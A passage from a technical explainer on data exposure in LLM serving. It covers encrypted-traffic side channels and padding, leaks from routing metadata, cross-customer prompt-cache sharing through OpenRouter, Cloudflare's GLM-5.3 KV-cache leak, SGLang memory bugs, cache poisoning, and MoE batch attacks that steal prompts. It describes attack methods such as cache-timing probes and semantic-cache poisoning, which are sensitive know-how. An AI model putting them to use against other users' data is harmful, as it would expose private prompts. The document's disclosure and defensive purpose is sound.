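| Send 20 steps together | Medical questions, REST | 100% | 52% | Less frequent updates |
| Random padding on Microsoft Azure | Topic | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra traffic |
| Send 5 tokens together | Topic | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less frequent updates |
| Insert fake packets | Topic | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |

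Padding every packet to the same size reduced the attack's accuracy on medical questions to about the level of guessing for all three drafting methods tested. Random padding came close to that for LADE and BiLD, but not for REST. The figure of 230 exaggerates how much same-size padding increases traffic, because it counts only the text, not the formatting around each token. Carlini and Nasr found that Anthropic wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting. With that much overhead, padding the text to 1,024 bytes would make each single-token packet about eight times larger, and an answer would still be small compared with a typical web page.

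Grouping needs no extra data and gives a safety check more text to judge at once, but it makes the answer appear in jumps. If a step takes 30 ms, a user who receives 20 steps together sees new text every 0.6 seconds. McDonald and Bar Or found that groups of five tokens removed most of the topic leak for most of the models they tried but barely helped for GPT-4o mini, and they could not explain why.

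Sending tokens at a fixed rate removes the timing signal completely. At each interval, the server sends one token, or an empty message if none is ready. Carlini and Nasr calculated the overhead from GPT-4o's response times. At one message every 10 ms, users would notice almost no delay, but traffic would grow by 50% to 300%. At one every 80 ms, traffic would grow by less than 10%, with an average delay of 4 to 13 ms per token. The slower rate suits 2024 speeds better than current ones. Cloudflare now produces most tokens in under 30 ms, so the 80 ms interval would make its answers more than twice as slow. The messages must also be the same size, or they will still reveal text lengths.

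Hiding only packet sizes or only timing leaves the other signal available to an observer. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier identified the kind of request 67.4% of the time with all its measurements, 59.0% without packet sizes, and 60.1% without timing.

### Which providers have acted

Cloudflare began adding random padding to its streamed answers in March 2024, in response to the earlier token-length attack. McDonald and Bar Or notified 28 providers of their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each streamed message. Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply.

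McDonald and Bar Or published before-and-after results only for Microsoft's padding, which lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. They still consider the remaining risk probably impractical to exploit with current methods. Their main test partly supports this. In that test, the same Azure model scored 93.4% before the fix, and they projected that an observer trying to catch 10% of the rare target conversations would be right only 2.3% of the time when flagging one. An observer who watches one person over many conversations could do better.

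Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots already combined padding with grouping, so an observer saw only a few large packets. They considered this the strongest protection of any service they surveyed and did not test their attack against it. The same companies' APIs grouped only about two tokens per packet. Zhang and colleagues knew of no provider except Cloudflare that padded API traffic, so their GPT-4o results may predate OpenAI's fix.

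The model provider's padding also protects only the connection between the provider and its direct customer. If that customer runs a chat app, the app removes the padding and often streams the text to its users one token at a time. An observer near the user then sees the full pattern, which is why the app built on a GPT model leaked more than the GPT-4o API. The app's developer has to add padding or grouping on that last connection. Zhang and colleagues found that popular tools for building such apps, including the web framework Next.js, did not support this.

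## What does request routing expose?

Request routing creates three kinds of exposure. Cache-aware routing sends a request to a machine that already holds a matching prefix, so similar prompts from different tenants end up on the same machine. Model routing chooses a cheaper or stronger model based on the prompt, so the model's name in a log or on a bill is a clue to the topic. A routing service forwards requests to another company, often under the service's own account, which prevents the provider from telling the service's customers apart. In late 2025, this arrangement let separate customers of one routing service get cache hits on each other's prompts at three providers. All three providers prevented these shared hits when the customers connected directly.

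### Sending similar prompts to the same machine

In *Prompt caching*, Cloudflare asks customers to send an identifier for each session, and the router sends requests with the same identifier to the same copy of the model. Chen and colleagues at Cloudflare credit this identifier with raising the share of input tokens that are cached from 60% to 80% at peak times. The share left for the GPUs to process therefore falls from 40% to 20%, which roughly halves the prefill work for the same traffic.

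A router that uses session identifiers keeps one user's requests together, but a router that compares text also sends different users' requests to the same machine when their text matches. Sun and Xiao tested a router from the vLLM project that sends each request to the machine with the longest matching prefix, regardless of who sent that prefix. It sent the attacker's test request to the machine that held the victim's text. With a router that took the machines in turn, the test request reached that machine about half the time with two machines and in 13% of trials with four.

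Scattering requests this way costs honest users as much as it costs the attacker. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a request reaches a machine holding its prefix, $h$ the number of tokens that a hit saves, and $a$ the advantage that an attacker is sure to have when a test always reaches the right machine. Sun and Xiao show that both quantities shrink by the same factor:

$$\text{average saving}=\pi h,\qquad \text{attacker's assured advantage}=\pi a$$

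With $N$ machines and random assignment, $\pi$ is $1/N$. Good cache-aware routing or a cache shared across a cluster, such as Cloudflare's, brings it close to 1.

Operators can keep the savings if they route similar prompts together only within one trust domain. OpenAI, for example, chooses machines partly by a hash of the prompt's first tokens, but only within an organization.

Fireworks's *Prompt caching* describes separate settings for routing and cache isolation. A session identifier influences which machine gets a request, while an isolation key prevents cache reuse even when two prompts are identical. Two users with different session identifiers can still be routed to the same machine, so only the isolation key guarantees that they don't share cache entries.

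### What the choice of model reveals

A model router uses the prompt to choose a model, so its choice carries some information about the prompt. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) measures how much, using about 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The most likely observers are insiders. Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found that at least six can record each request's model, time and caller without storing its text. OpenRouter and LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, do this by default. Every member of an OpenRouter organization can see the model, cost and timing of every other member's requests. These records can outlast the text, since LiteLLM never deletes its spending logs unless an operator configures it to. An employer could search the records for staff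 who often ask about their health, while those staff believe that turning off content logging protects them.

Chen ran two open routers, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001, over the requests and set each one to send half of the ordinary requests to the strong model. Logs often show a request's length anyway, so the study compared sensitive requests with ordinary ones of similar length:

$$\Delta=p_{\text{sensitive}}-p_{\text{ordinary}}$$

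Here $p_{\text{sensitive}}$ is the share of requests on a sensitive topic that reached the strong model, and $p_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the share for ordinary requests with the same mix of lengths. The table gives $\Delta$ in percentage points.

| Topic | RouteLLM | notdiamond-0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | −32 | −28 |
| Self-harm | −24 | −10 |
| Medical | −33 | −15 |
| Sexual | +10 | −5 |
| Violence | +7 | −5 |

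The two routers handle sexual and violent requests differently, so an observer has to learn how each one routes them. Some of the gaps are also inflated because people repeatedly paste the same prompts into public chatbots. On harassment and self-harm prompts that had not appeared in the exploratory data, RouteLLM's gaps shrank to 19 points each. The other router's gap shrank to 17 points for harassment and to almost nothing for self-harm.

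A single decision says little about a single request. About 3.3% of the WildChat requests were medical, and RouteLLM sent 81% of those to the weak model. If it sends 50% of all other requests there, an observer who sees the weak model in the log can raise the probability that the request was medical only to about 5%:

$$\frac{0.033\times0.81}{0.033\times0.81+0.967\times0.50}\approx0.052$$

Routing records can reveal more about a user as they accumulate, however. Chen compared users who asked medical questions in at least a fifth of their requests with users who never asked any. The observer saw only how many of each user's first 20 requests went to the strong model. Given one user from each group, the observer identified the frequent medical asker 71% of the time, compared with 54% from message lengths alone and 50% by guessing. This was below the 75% target Chen had set in advance. Using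 a detailed log instead of the count raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, so a bill that lists requests by model reveals most of what the log does.

Routers that sort by subject reveal far more. The figure was 92% for a third router, which labels each request's field, though Chen calls this an upper estimate because the same labels had helped select the messages to check. If a service sends sensitive requests to a particular model, as some do for safety, the model's name reveals that the request was classed as sensitive.

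The medical results are the least certain part of the study. A language model labelled which requests were medical, and only 70% of its positive labels matched the reference answers in a check, below the 85% Chen had required. An AI assistant supplied those reference answers. The observer also had labelled examples from half of the users, which a real insider would have to approximate. Both routers that choose by cost are small open models. Not Diamond told Chen that it had not actively developed notdiamond-0001 for several years, and nobody has yet measured this leak in a hosted commercial router.

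### Evening out the routes

Chen's most successful mitigation groups requests of similar length. Within each group, it sends the same share of every topic to the strong model, choosing the requests the router scored highest. With accurate topic labels, this cut RouteLLM's medical gap from 33 points to 0.1.

On RouterBench, a benchmark that records how accurately and at what price different models answer each question, the change shifted accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and lowered spending by 2% to 4%. Accuracy barely shifted because most of the routers' unequal treatment wasn't improving it. They sent questions on medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law to the weak model 13 to 42 points more often than other questions. An ideal router with the same budget, choosing by which model actually did better, would have had gaps of 1 to 11 points. RouteLLM was 1.3 points less accurate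 on this benchmark than choosing at random.

This approach depends on accurate labels. When a lightweight classifier supplied the labels instead, the medical gap fell only to 15 points. Even with accurate labels, an observer could still pick out frequent medical askers 60% of the time, down from 72% in this part of the study. The operator also has to classify every request by sensitive topic and keep those classifications out of the logs.

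Each flagged topic also needs separate analysis. In the LMSYS data, RouteLLM sent disproportionately many sexual requests and disproportionately few harassment requests to the strong model. These differences offset each other when Chen pooled all the flagged topics, while the self-harm gap barely changed.

Simpler measures did worse. Keeping one model for a whole conversation lowered the observer's success from 72% to 69%. Another rule split each user's requests evenly between the two models, which made the count uninformative after an even number of requests. It did this by following the router's decision on each odd-numbered request and sending the next request to the other model, so the ordered log still contained half of the router's original decisions. An observer who used only those decisions was right 73% of the time after 20 requests, about as often as with no defence. The rule also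 lost 77% of the benefit of routing, by the router's estimate.

All of this applies to people who can read logs or bills. Pouryousef and colleagues have shown that a network observer can often identify the model from encrypted traffic, so outsiders could also learn which model the router chose, but Chen did not test this.

### When a routing service merges its customers

Providers that keep a separate cache for each account assume that the users of an account trust one another. A routing service breaks that assumption if it sends thousands of unrelated customers' requests through one account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether OpenRouter's customers share a cache in this way.

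In November and December 2025, Fahey tested one model at each of three providers: GPT-4o mini at OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b at Groq and Qwen3-8B at Fireworks. Fahey reached each model by three routes: directly, through OpenRouter using OpenRouter's account with the provider, and through OpenRouter using the customer's own account with the provider, an option called "bring your own key". On every route, Fahey played both victim and attacker, first with one account and then with two, and collected 250 pairs of readings for each combination. The evidence for a shared cache came from Gu and colleagues' timing test or from the provider's counts of cached tokens.

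The results with two separate accounts were:

| Provider | Direct | Through OpenRouter's account | Through OpenRouter with customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Hit rate of 100% in token counts | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear timing difference ($p=4\times10^{-15}$) | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Hits in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

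At Groq, an audit based on timing alone would have missed the sharing, because response times did not differ enough to pass the test. At Fireworks, which gave no token counts on this route, the average time to first token was 386 ms for prompts the other account had sent and 428 ms for new ones.

The OpenAI result needs more care because only 4.8% of requests, about 12 in 250, were hits, while Fahey's own rule for token counts required more than half. Those hits are still hard to explain without a shared cache, since the prompts were thousands of random letters long and would not match by accident. But an attacker could not have relied on a cache that produced hits so rarely. The rate may be low because OpenAI spreads an organization's requests over several machines.

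Fahey concludes that OpenRouter's shared account caused the sharing. Sun and colleagues object that bringing one's own key changes the account, the pool of capacity, the route and the choice of machine all at once, so the comparison can't show which one matters. In their own study of five gateways, they changed these separately and found that requests from different customers met only when the gateway picked the same part of its pool for both. They also found that when one relay forwards to another, the inner relay can overwrite the label that the outer one uses to keep customers apart, so a company may expose a customer it has never dealt with.

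In a shared account, automatic caching exposes every sufficiently long prompt, while opt-in caching exposes only the prompts that customers mark for caching.

*CacheProbe* tests only whether a known prefix is in the cache. Fahey suggests that an attacker could then reconstruct other users' prompts token by token, but the paper does not show this.

### Who can separate the customers

Only the routing service knows which customer sent each request, but it can't keep customers' caches separate unless the provider accepts a value for doing so. Customers can protect themselves only by giving up some of the service's benefits.

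Several providers now accept such a value, including Fireworks with its isolation key. In 2025, Fahey described OpenAI's cache key as a routing hint that could not guarantee separation, but OpenAI now suggests using it to separate an app's users. A routing service could send a different key for each of its customers.

This is still necessary with narrower account boundaries. Anthropic began separating by workspace in February 2026, but an intermediary that puts all its customers in one workspace gains nothing from the change.

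Providers do not always separate users' caches by default. W&B, which hosts open models, warns in *Prefix caching* that requests with identical prefixes may reuse a cache on shared infrastructure unless the caller supplies a salt. A company that rents a dedicated deployment from Fireworks gets one cache for all its requests by default, even if it serves many customers.

According to OpenRouter's *Response Caching*, its own optional cache of finished answers already keeps each API key's entries separate, even within one account. This cache is distinct from the ones that providers keep. According to OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching*, the service also sends the provider Z.AI a value derived from the customer's account with every request. This value is meant to raise the hit rate and may not isolate customers, but it shows that OpenRouter can pass on a different value for each customer.

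Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond when invited to view it. OpenRouter's prompt caching guide describes no boundary between customers in providers' caches.

For now, customers with sensitive prompts can use their own provider keys, which stopped the detected sharing in all three of Fahey's tests. They lose the convenience of a single account, however, and possibly better prices. With OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onward, they can also turn off caching for individual requests through OpenRouter. This keeps a sensitive prompt out of the shared cache, but they pay the full input price each time they send it.

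## Can one user's text reach another user's answer?

Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 answers from GLM-5.3, an open model on Cloudflare's Workers AI service, contained text from other customers' requests. A wrong setting at Cloudflare and a bug in the SGLang engine together made the model read memory that still held earlier customers' data. The recipients did not have to guess a prompt or measure a response time to get this text.

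Other faults can mix up users' data. A late copy between machines can overwrite another request's memory, and a cache can return an entry that should not match. In a few model designs, requests in the same batch compete for space. Many of these faults would make an answer wrong without revealing another user's text.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

Cloudflare runs GLM-5.3 with prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. SGLang's *PD Disaggregation* gives two reasons for separating them. On a shared machine, new prompts keep interrupting answers already in progress. When an operator spreads the work over several GPUs, one may also be processing a prompt while another is producing output, which slows the output.

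After the split, the KV cache has to travel from one machine to the other:

1. The decode machine reserves memory for the request's KV cache. By default, SGLang does this before prefill has finished.
2. The prefill machine processes the prompt and stores the keys and values in its own memory, in fixed-size pages.
3. The prefill machine copies those pages over the network, straight into the reserved memory on the decode machine.
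4. The decode machine reads the reserved pages and produces the answer.

Reserving memory early lets the copying start while the prefill machine is still working on later parts of a long prompt. But a long prompt then holds unused memory on the decode machine, so SGLang also offers a setting that delays the reservation.

Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, explains that when a request ends, inference engines commonly leave the old contents of its pages in place, for speed, and let the next request overwrite them. This is safe only if the system fills each of the new request's pages before the model reads it.

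### How the Cloudflare leak happened

Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. Cloudflare had set the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280. All 155 affected answers were replies to prompts that exceeded the cache's capacity.

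SGLang detected that such a prompt was too long, marked the request as rejected and replaced the prompt with a one-token placeholder. The customer should have received an error. But according to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), a later step checked only whether the request had finished, not whether it had been rejected, so SGLang continued decoding it.

The prefill machine wrote one page, which was enough for the placeholder. The decode machine had reserved pages for the whole prompt, and it read all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a page holds 64 tokens. A prompt of 700,000 tokens then needs

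$$\left\lceil\frac{700{,}000}{64}\right\rceil=10{,}938\ \text{pages}$$

Only one of those pages would be new. The other 10,937 would hold whatever earlier requests had left there.

A model treats any keys and values it reads as its context. In the Cloudflare incident, the model therefore wrote a fluent answer that drew on other people's prompts, and the server returned it with the usual success code. Baba Aissa also notes in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu* (2026) that customers saw no error message.

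The leaked text came from requests that other customers had sent to the same model shortly before, and the recipients could not choose whose text they got. Cache salts would not have prevented the leak, because they only limit which stored blocks a request can find by lookup, and the decode machine was reading pages that SGLang had reserved for the recipient's own request.

Ordinary tuning can give a service's prefill and decode machines different KV cache capacities. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, published about three weeks before the GLM-5.3 launch, describes storing the cache in 8-bit numbers on decode machines and in 16-bit numbers on prefill machines. For another model, Kimi K2.6, the 8-bit format raised the capacity from about 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million. The post does not explain GLM-5.3's settings, but an operator who checked only the decode side of such a system could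 easily overestimate how long a prompt it can handle. Cornelißen advises operators to recheck the cache size against the context length after every change to the weights, their compression or their distribution across GPUs.

### Why nobody noticed earlier

Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before launch. It expected SGLang to reject prompts that were too long, which would have inconvenienced customers but done no harm. Its tests checked status codes and the speed and streaming of the output, but not what the answers said. A leaking answer passed because it arrived at normal speed with a success code. A test that placed a fact in a 700,000-token prompt and then asked for it would probably have exposed the fault, since the model never received the prompt.

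Another SGLang user had reported the same bug as garbage output on 6 July, more than seven weeks before Cloudflare launched the model. The description was reasonable, because the model's output depends on what the leftover pages contain. On a private test server, those pages may hold fragments of the tester's own earlier prompts, which look like nonsense, but on a busy public service they hold customers' data. Engineers who receive a report of garbage output from a server with shared memory therefore have reason to check the source of the text.

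Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, found the leak and reported it late on 8 September through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws. Cloudflare declared an incident the next day and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC, then corrected the configuration, installed a patched engine and restored public access at 19:40.

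Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had deliberately exploited the bug, and the affected requests looked like normal use of long prompts. The total of 155 is the number of answers that contained other customers' data. The number of customers whose data leaked could be higher or lower, because a single answer may draw on pages left by several requests.

At the time, Cloudflare's status page listed the event as "Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors" and did not mention exposed data, according to Digital Matters. Cloudflare published its full account on 26 October, almost seven weeks after the fix and on the same day as a post by the SGLang team. Digital Matters and Cornelißen both note that Cloudflare did not say in this account whether it had contacted the affected customers.

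### Copies that arrive too late

The SGLang team's post, *SGLang security update*, describes a wider class of faults, which Cornelißen summarizes. A request may end early, for example because the user closed the page, while the prefill machine is still copying its KV cache to the decode machine. If the decode machine then frees the memory reserved for that copy and gives it to a new request, the rest of the copy can overwrite the new request's cache. The new user's answer would then depend partly on the cancelled prompt.

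The SGLang team calls this a "distributed use-after-free". A use-after-free is an old programming error in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. It is harder to avoid here because one machine gives up the memory while another is still writing to it.

A cancellation at the wrong moment is enough to cause a late copy, even without a huge prompt or an undersized cache. SGLang's default configurations had been vulnerable since the 0.4 series in early 2025, but only in installations that ran prefill and decode on separate servers and copied the cache with one of three transfer tools (Mooncake, NIXL or MORI). Cornelißen does not report any customer data leaking this way.

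Still, many operators may have had to act. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) reports that SGLang runs in production on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but does not give the number that run split prefill and decode.

### Fixes and their limits

Cloudflare enlarged the prefill cache to about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the longest prompt the model accepts. It now compares the two sizes before each deployment. Its patched engine also rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines.

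Other operators had to wait for new releases in October. SGLang version 0.5.21 protects systems that use Mooncake or NIXL by default, while those that use MORI need version 0.5.22, released on 19 October. Some fixes were not due until version 0.5.23, and the SGLang team did not add the fixes to older release series. Operators who could not upgrade from 0.5.19 or 0.5.20 could change certain settings as a temporary measure, but the team does not consider this a substitute for upgrading.

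LMSYS now also classes any silent override of a user's explicit setting in SGLang as a bug. In version 1.0, released on 4 December 2026, the server refuses to start or returns an error in several cases where it used to adjust or ignore a setting and carry on. The rule concerns settings, but the Cloudflare leak began with a similar fault, in which the software silently replaced a prompt and carried on.

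Two additional checks can detect some memory faults while the server is running. The first is SGLang's optional checksum, a short number that changes if the data it is computed from changes. The decode machine uses it to test whether the cache it received matches the one the prefill machine sent. The checksum is off by default because it takes extra work, and it does not yet support every model architecture.

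The other check, Cloudflare's own, gives each page of memory a tag and changes the tag whenever the page passes to a new request. The server records which pages each request should use and what their tags should be. If a page's tag does not match the record when the model is about to read the cache, the server aborts the request. On a mid-sized model, the check lowered throughput by 0.38% to 0.79% and raised the 95th-percentile delay by 0.42% to 0.80%. Those tests used at most eight requests at a time, so they do not show how much the check slows a fully loaded machine. Cloudflare enables the check separately for each deployment.

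Page tags would probably not have stopped the GLM-5.3 leak. They detect attempts to read another request's page, but here the pages belonged to the right request and contained the wrong data. A late copy poses the same problem because it changes a page's contents after the page has been correctly reassigned. A checksum suits these faults better because it checks the contents, provided that it covers every page the model will read and nothing overwrites a page after the comparison. Erasing pages between requests would have produced a meaningless answer instead of the GLM-5.3 leak, but it would slow serving somewhat and would not stop a late copy.

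### Cache entries that match by mistake

A cache can also supply the wrong data even when the machines copy everything correctly. If two different blocks of text have the same hash (a collision), the later request reuses keys and values computed from text its sender never wrote, so the answer may be wrong even if it reveals nothing about that text.

Accidental collisions are rare if the hash is long enough. For $n$ different blocks and a hash of $b$ bits that behaves like a random number, the probability of at least one collision is roughly

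$$\frac{n^2}{2^{\,b+1}}$$

For a billion blocks, this is about 2.7% with a 64-bit hash and about $4\times10^{-60}$ with a 256-bit one.

An attacker can also cause a collision deliberately. In cache poisoning, the attacker stores an entry that will match another user's request, so that the model processes the attacker's text in place of the victim's. To do this, the attacker must be able to predict the hash. Older versions of vLLM used a general-purpose Python hash function, and a change in Python 3.12 made its results easier to predict. vLLM fixed this vulnerability (CVE-2025-25183) in version 0.7.2, and the cryptographic hash it now uses by default makes collisions impractical to construct.

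Even with a good hash function, different inputs can get the same hash if the engine leaves out part of the input. According to CVE-2025-46722, some vLLM versions before 0.9.0 hashed an image's pixel values without its width and height, so two images of different shapes could be treated as the same image.

Semantic caches are easier to poison because they match questions that are similar but not identical. An attacker can ask a question close to one that other people are likely to ask, worded so that the model gives a misleading answer. If the cache stores that answer for everyone, later users who ask a similar question receive it without the model processing their question. Giving each tenant a separate index prevents this attack between tenants and also stops timing leaks between them.

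### Keys that omit how an entry was made

Two requests with identical text can still need different cache entries. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when many machines share a store of KV caches outside the engines. Each machine's engine tracks which version of the model computed an entry and which tenants may use it, but the shared store often does not.

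The clearest example involves adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights that suit it to one task or customer. Operators often run many adapters on one base model. If one machine processes a prompt with adapter A and saves the KV cache, a second machine that receives the same prompt for adapter B can find that cache entry by matching only the text. It then generates the answer with adapter B from keys and values computed with adapter A. This can happen without an attacker, and neither machine reports an error.

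Song and colleagues read the source code of three components that connect vLLM to shared stores. All three built their keys from the text and a few general details, such as the model's name, and omitted the adapter, the version and precision of the weights, and the cache salt. The researchers then reproduced such mix-ups on vLLM and two releases of SGLang, using 12 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The effects varied greatly:

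| What the shared key omitted | How requests come to differ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Customers or tasks use different adapters | Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64 |
| Number format of the KV cache | Machines store keys and values differently | Reasoning accuracy fell from 0.94 to zero |
| Version of the weights | Old and new versions run together during an update | Harm depended on the model and task |
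| Precision of the weights | Some machines use compressed weights | Answers changed, with no significant loss of accuracy |
| Cache salt | Tenants are meant to have separate caches | An attacker identified the victim's prompt with 93% accuracy |

In the first four cases, both requests contained the same text, so the user does not receive anyone else's words. The answer is unreliable, but it discloses nothing confidential, except perhaps some influence from another customer's adapter. Omitting the salt is the privacy failure, because it restores the timing leak between tenants, even when the attacker and the victim use different machines. The attacker in that test only had to pick the right prompt from a list of candidates.

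The result for weight precision is consistent with the practice of some operators, who mix precisions on purpose. Cloudflare runs GLM 5.2 with 8-bit weights for prefill and 4-bit weights for decode, so every answer combines keys and values from one version of the weights with output from the other. On Cloudflare's benchmarks, the two versions scored within about 0.8 percentage points of each other.

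To prevent accidental mixing, Song and colleagues propose a rule for cache keys. Let $x$ be the text, $m$ the general details that existing keys include, $c$ the exact configuration that computed the entry, and $s$ the group of users allowed to share it. The existing components compute a key $K(x,m)$. The proposed key is $K(x,m,c,s)$, and it must satisfy

$$K_1=K_2\ \Rightarrow\ c_1=c_2\ \text{ and }\ s_1=s_2$$

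Adding the missing values to the cache key can cause two problems. First, different machines may give the same adapter different internal numbers, so including those numbers in the key would prevent the machines from legitimately sharing entries. Second, in vLLM, the component that looks up an entry has access to the adapter and the salt, but the component that saves the entry may not. If only one of them adds the values, their keys differ and the lookup misses the stored entry. Song and colleagues therefore give each adapter a name that is the same on every machine and pass it to both components. A separate test program keeps the text fixed, changes one part of the configuration at a time, and reports any change that alters the keys and values but not the cache key.

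In their tests on vLLM and SGLang 0.5.20, this stopped all unsafe reuse and preserved legitimate reuse. The time for a cache hit changed by at most 0.34 ms, less than the normal variation between runs. However, the store needs more space because it keeps a copy for each configuration. With OPT-13B, for example, storing the same 2,000-token opening for ten adapters would take 16 gigabytes instead of 1.6.

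Operators can get part of this protection by manually switching to a new section of the store whenever they change the weights, their compression or the adapters. Song and colleagues cite a deployment guide with this instruction, but it works only if somebody remembers to follow it. The proposed key protects only data that a machine finds by lookup, so it would not have prevented the GLM-5.3 leak.

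### Requests in the same batch

In a standard model, requests in the same batch should affect each other's answers only through small rounding differences, as long as the engine tracks which memory belongs to which request.

Other optimizations leave less room for error in that bookkeeping. Storing the KV cache for Kimi K2.6 in 8-bit numbers let Cloudflare run 64 requests at once, while the 16-bit version ran out of memory beyond 32. Cloudflare warns that at its volumes even a one-in-a-billion mistake would occur regularly. At one mistake per billion output tokens, a deployment running at that test's highest rate, 2,192 tokens a second, would make one about every five days.

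Some model designs create a dependence between requests even when the bookkeeping is perfect. Kimi and GLM are mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Some implementations limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. With $T$ tokens in the batch, $E$ experts, $k$ experts per token and a slack factor $f$, a typical limit is

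$$C=f\,\frac{kT}{E}$$

With 64 tokens, eight experts, two experts per token and no slack ($f=1$), each expert accepts up to 16 tokens. If one user's tokens take all of one expert's 16 places, another user's token has to skip that expert, and its result changes.

In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed in a small experiment that an attacker could use this effect to alter the answers to other requests in the batch. A follow-up by the same researchers and Carlini, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), showed that it can also leak text. Their attacker recovered a victim's whole prompt from a two-layer version of Mixtral, using about 100 requests per token on average. The attack required experts that choose tokens from the whole batch, and the attacker's requests had to run in the same batch as the victim's.

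Neither attack works on a model that lets each token choose its experts and then processes every token, however many choose the same expert. DeepSeek-V3, for example, drops no tokens when it answers requests, according to its technical report. Letting experts choose the tokens is also awkward for generating text, because the choice can depend on tokens not yet generated. The published attacks are therefore unlikely to work on the main open models as operators normally run them. Companies with closed models seldom publish how they assign tokens to experts, so outsiders cannot rule out the problem there.

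## Can a served answer be reproduced for an audit?

An auditor who resends a logged request may get a different answer, even with the same model, settings and seed. The server rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how busy it is and what its cache holds, and the request includes neither. Cloudflare could reproduce the GLM-5.3 leak quickly, but reproducing the exact words of a particular answer is harder. SGLang and vLLM offer modes that make answers repeatable, but these slow the server down and help an audit only if the operator turned them on before serving the answer.

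### Why the order of addition matters

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the likeliest token. At higher temperatures, a seed fixes the random choices. Neither setting controls rounding. Suppose that a computer keeps three significant digits of every result. It then gets two different totals for the same three numbers:

$$(1000+4)+4\to1000+4\to1000\qquad\qquad 1000+(4+4)\to1000+8\to1010$$

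In the first sum, each 4 disappears in rounding. In the second, the two 4s are large enough together to change the total. GPUs usually keep more digits, but a model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, so the order still affects the result.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes varying answers to changes in batch size. In a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums on its own. In a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the GPU program may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial totals, which can change the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see, so the answer seems to vary at random. The paper rejects the common explanation that answers vary because GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. When an LLM answers a request,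 its calculations normally don't depend on which core finishes first, and the same batch gives the same result every time.

The cache can also change the grouping. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, an attention program processes tokens in blocks of 32. If none of 128 tokens are cached, it uses four blocks. If 80 are cached and the program handles cached and new tokens separately, it uses three blocks for the 80 and two for the other 48, so it adds up five partial results instead of four.

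Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, treat the answer $y$ as a function of everything that can affect it. In simplified form:

$$y=F(x,s,M,D,B)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the seed, $M$ the model, $D$ the deployment (engine version, and type and number of GPUs) and $B$ the state of the batch, including other users' requests and any cache hit. A server is batch-invariant if changing $B$ never changes $y$.

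Rounding differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a small difference like this can change the rest of an answer.

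Such changes can alter the final answer. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on an SGLang server with standard settings, its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also affect answers, especially for models that reason at length before answering.

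### Cache contents as a hidden input

*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured the effect of caching separately from the effect of batching. The test used 80 episodes of about ten requests each, from a benchmark in which a model completes tasks with simulated software tools. The server handled one request at a time, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Patodiya tested ten combinations of model, engine and weight format. The llama.cpp engine ran weights stored in 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits, and vLLM ran only 16-bit weights.

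With prefix caching off, Patodiya ran every episode twice in each combination, and all 800 repeats matched, including the probabilities the model gave its chosen tokens. With caching on, between 36.2% and 91.2% of episodes took a different course from the uncached run. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp and those of a separate test on single mathematics questions.

| Weight format | Episodes changed, original test | Episodes changed, average of ten random orders | Single questions changed |
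|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.2% | 37.4% | 3.5% |
| 8-bit | 61.3% | 59.5% | 44.5% |
| 4-bit | 75.0% | 82.5% | 41.5% |
| 3-bit | 77.5% | 77.1% | 48.0% |

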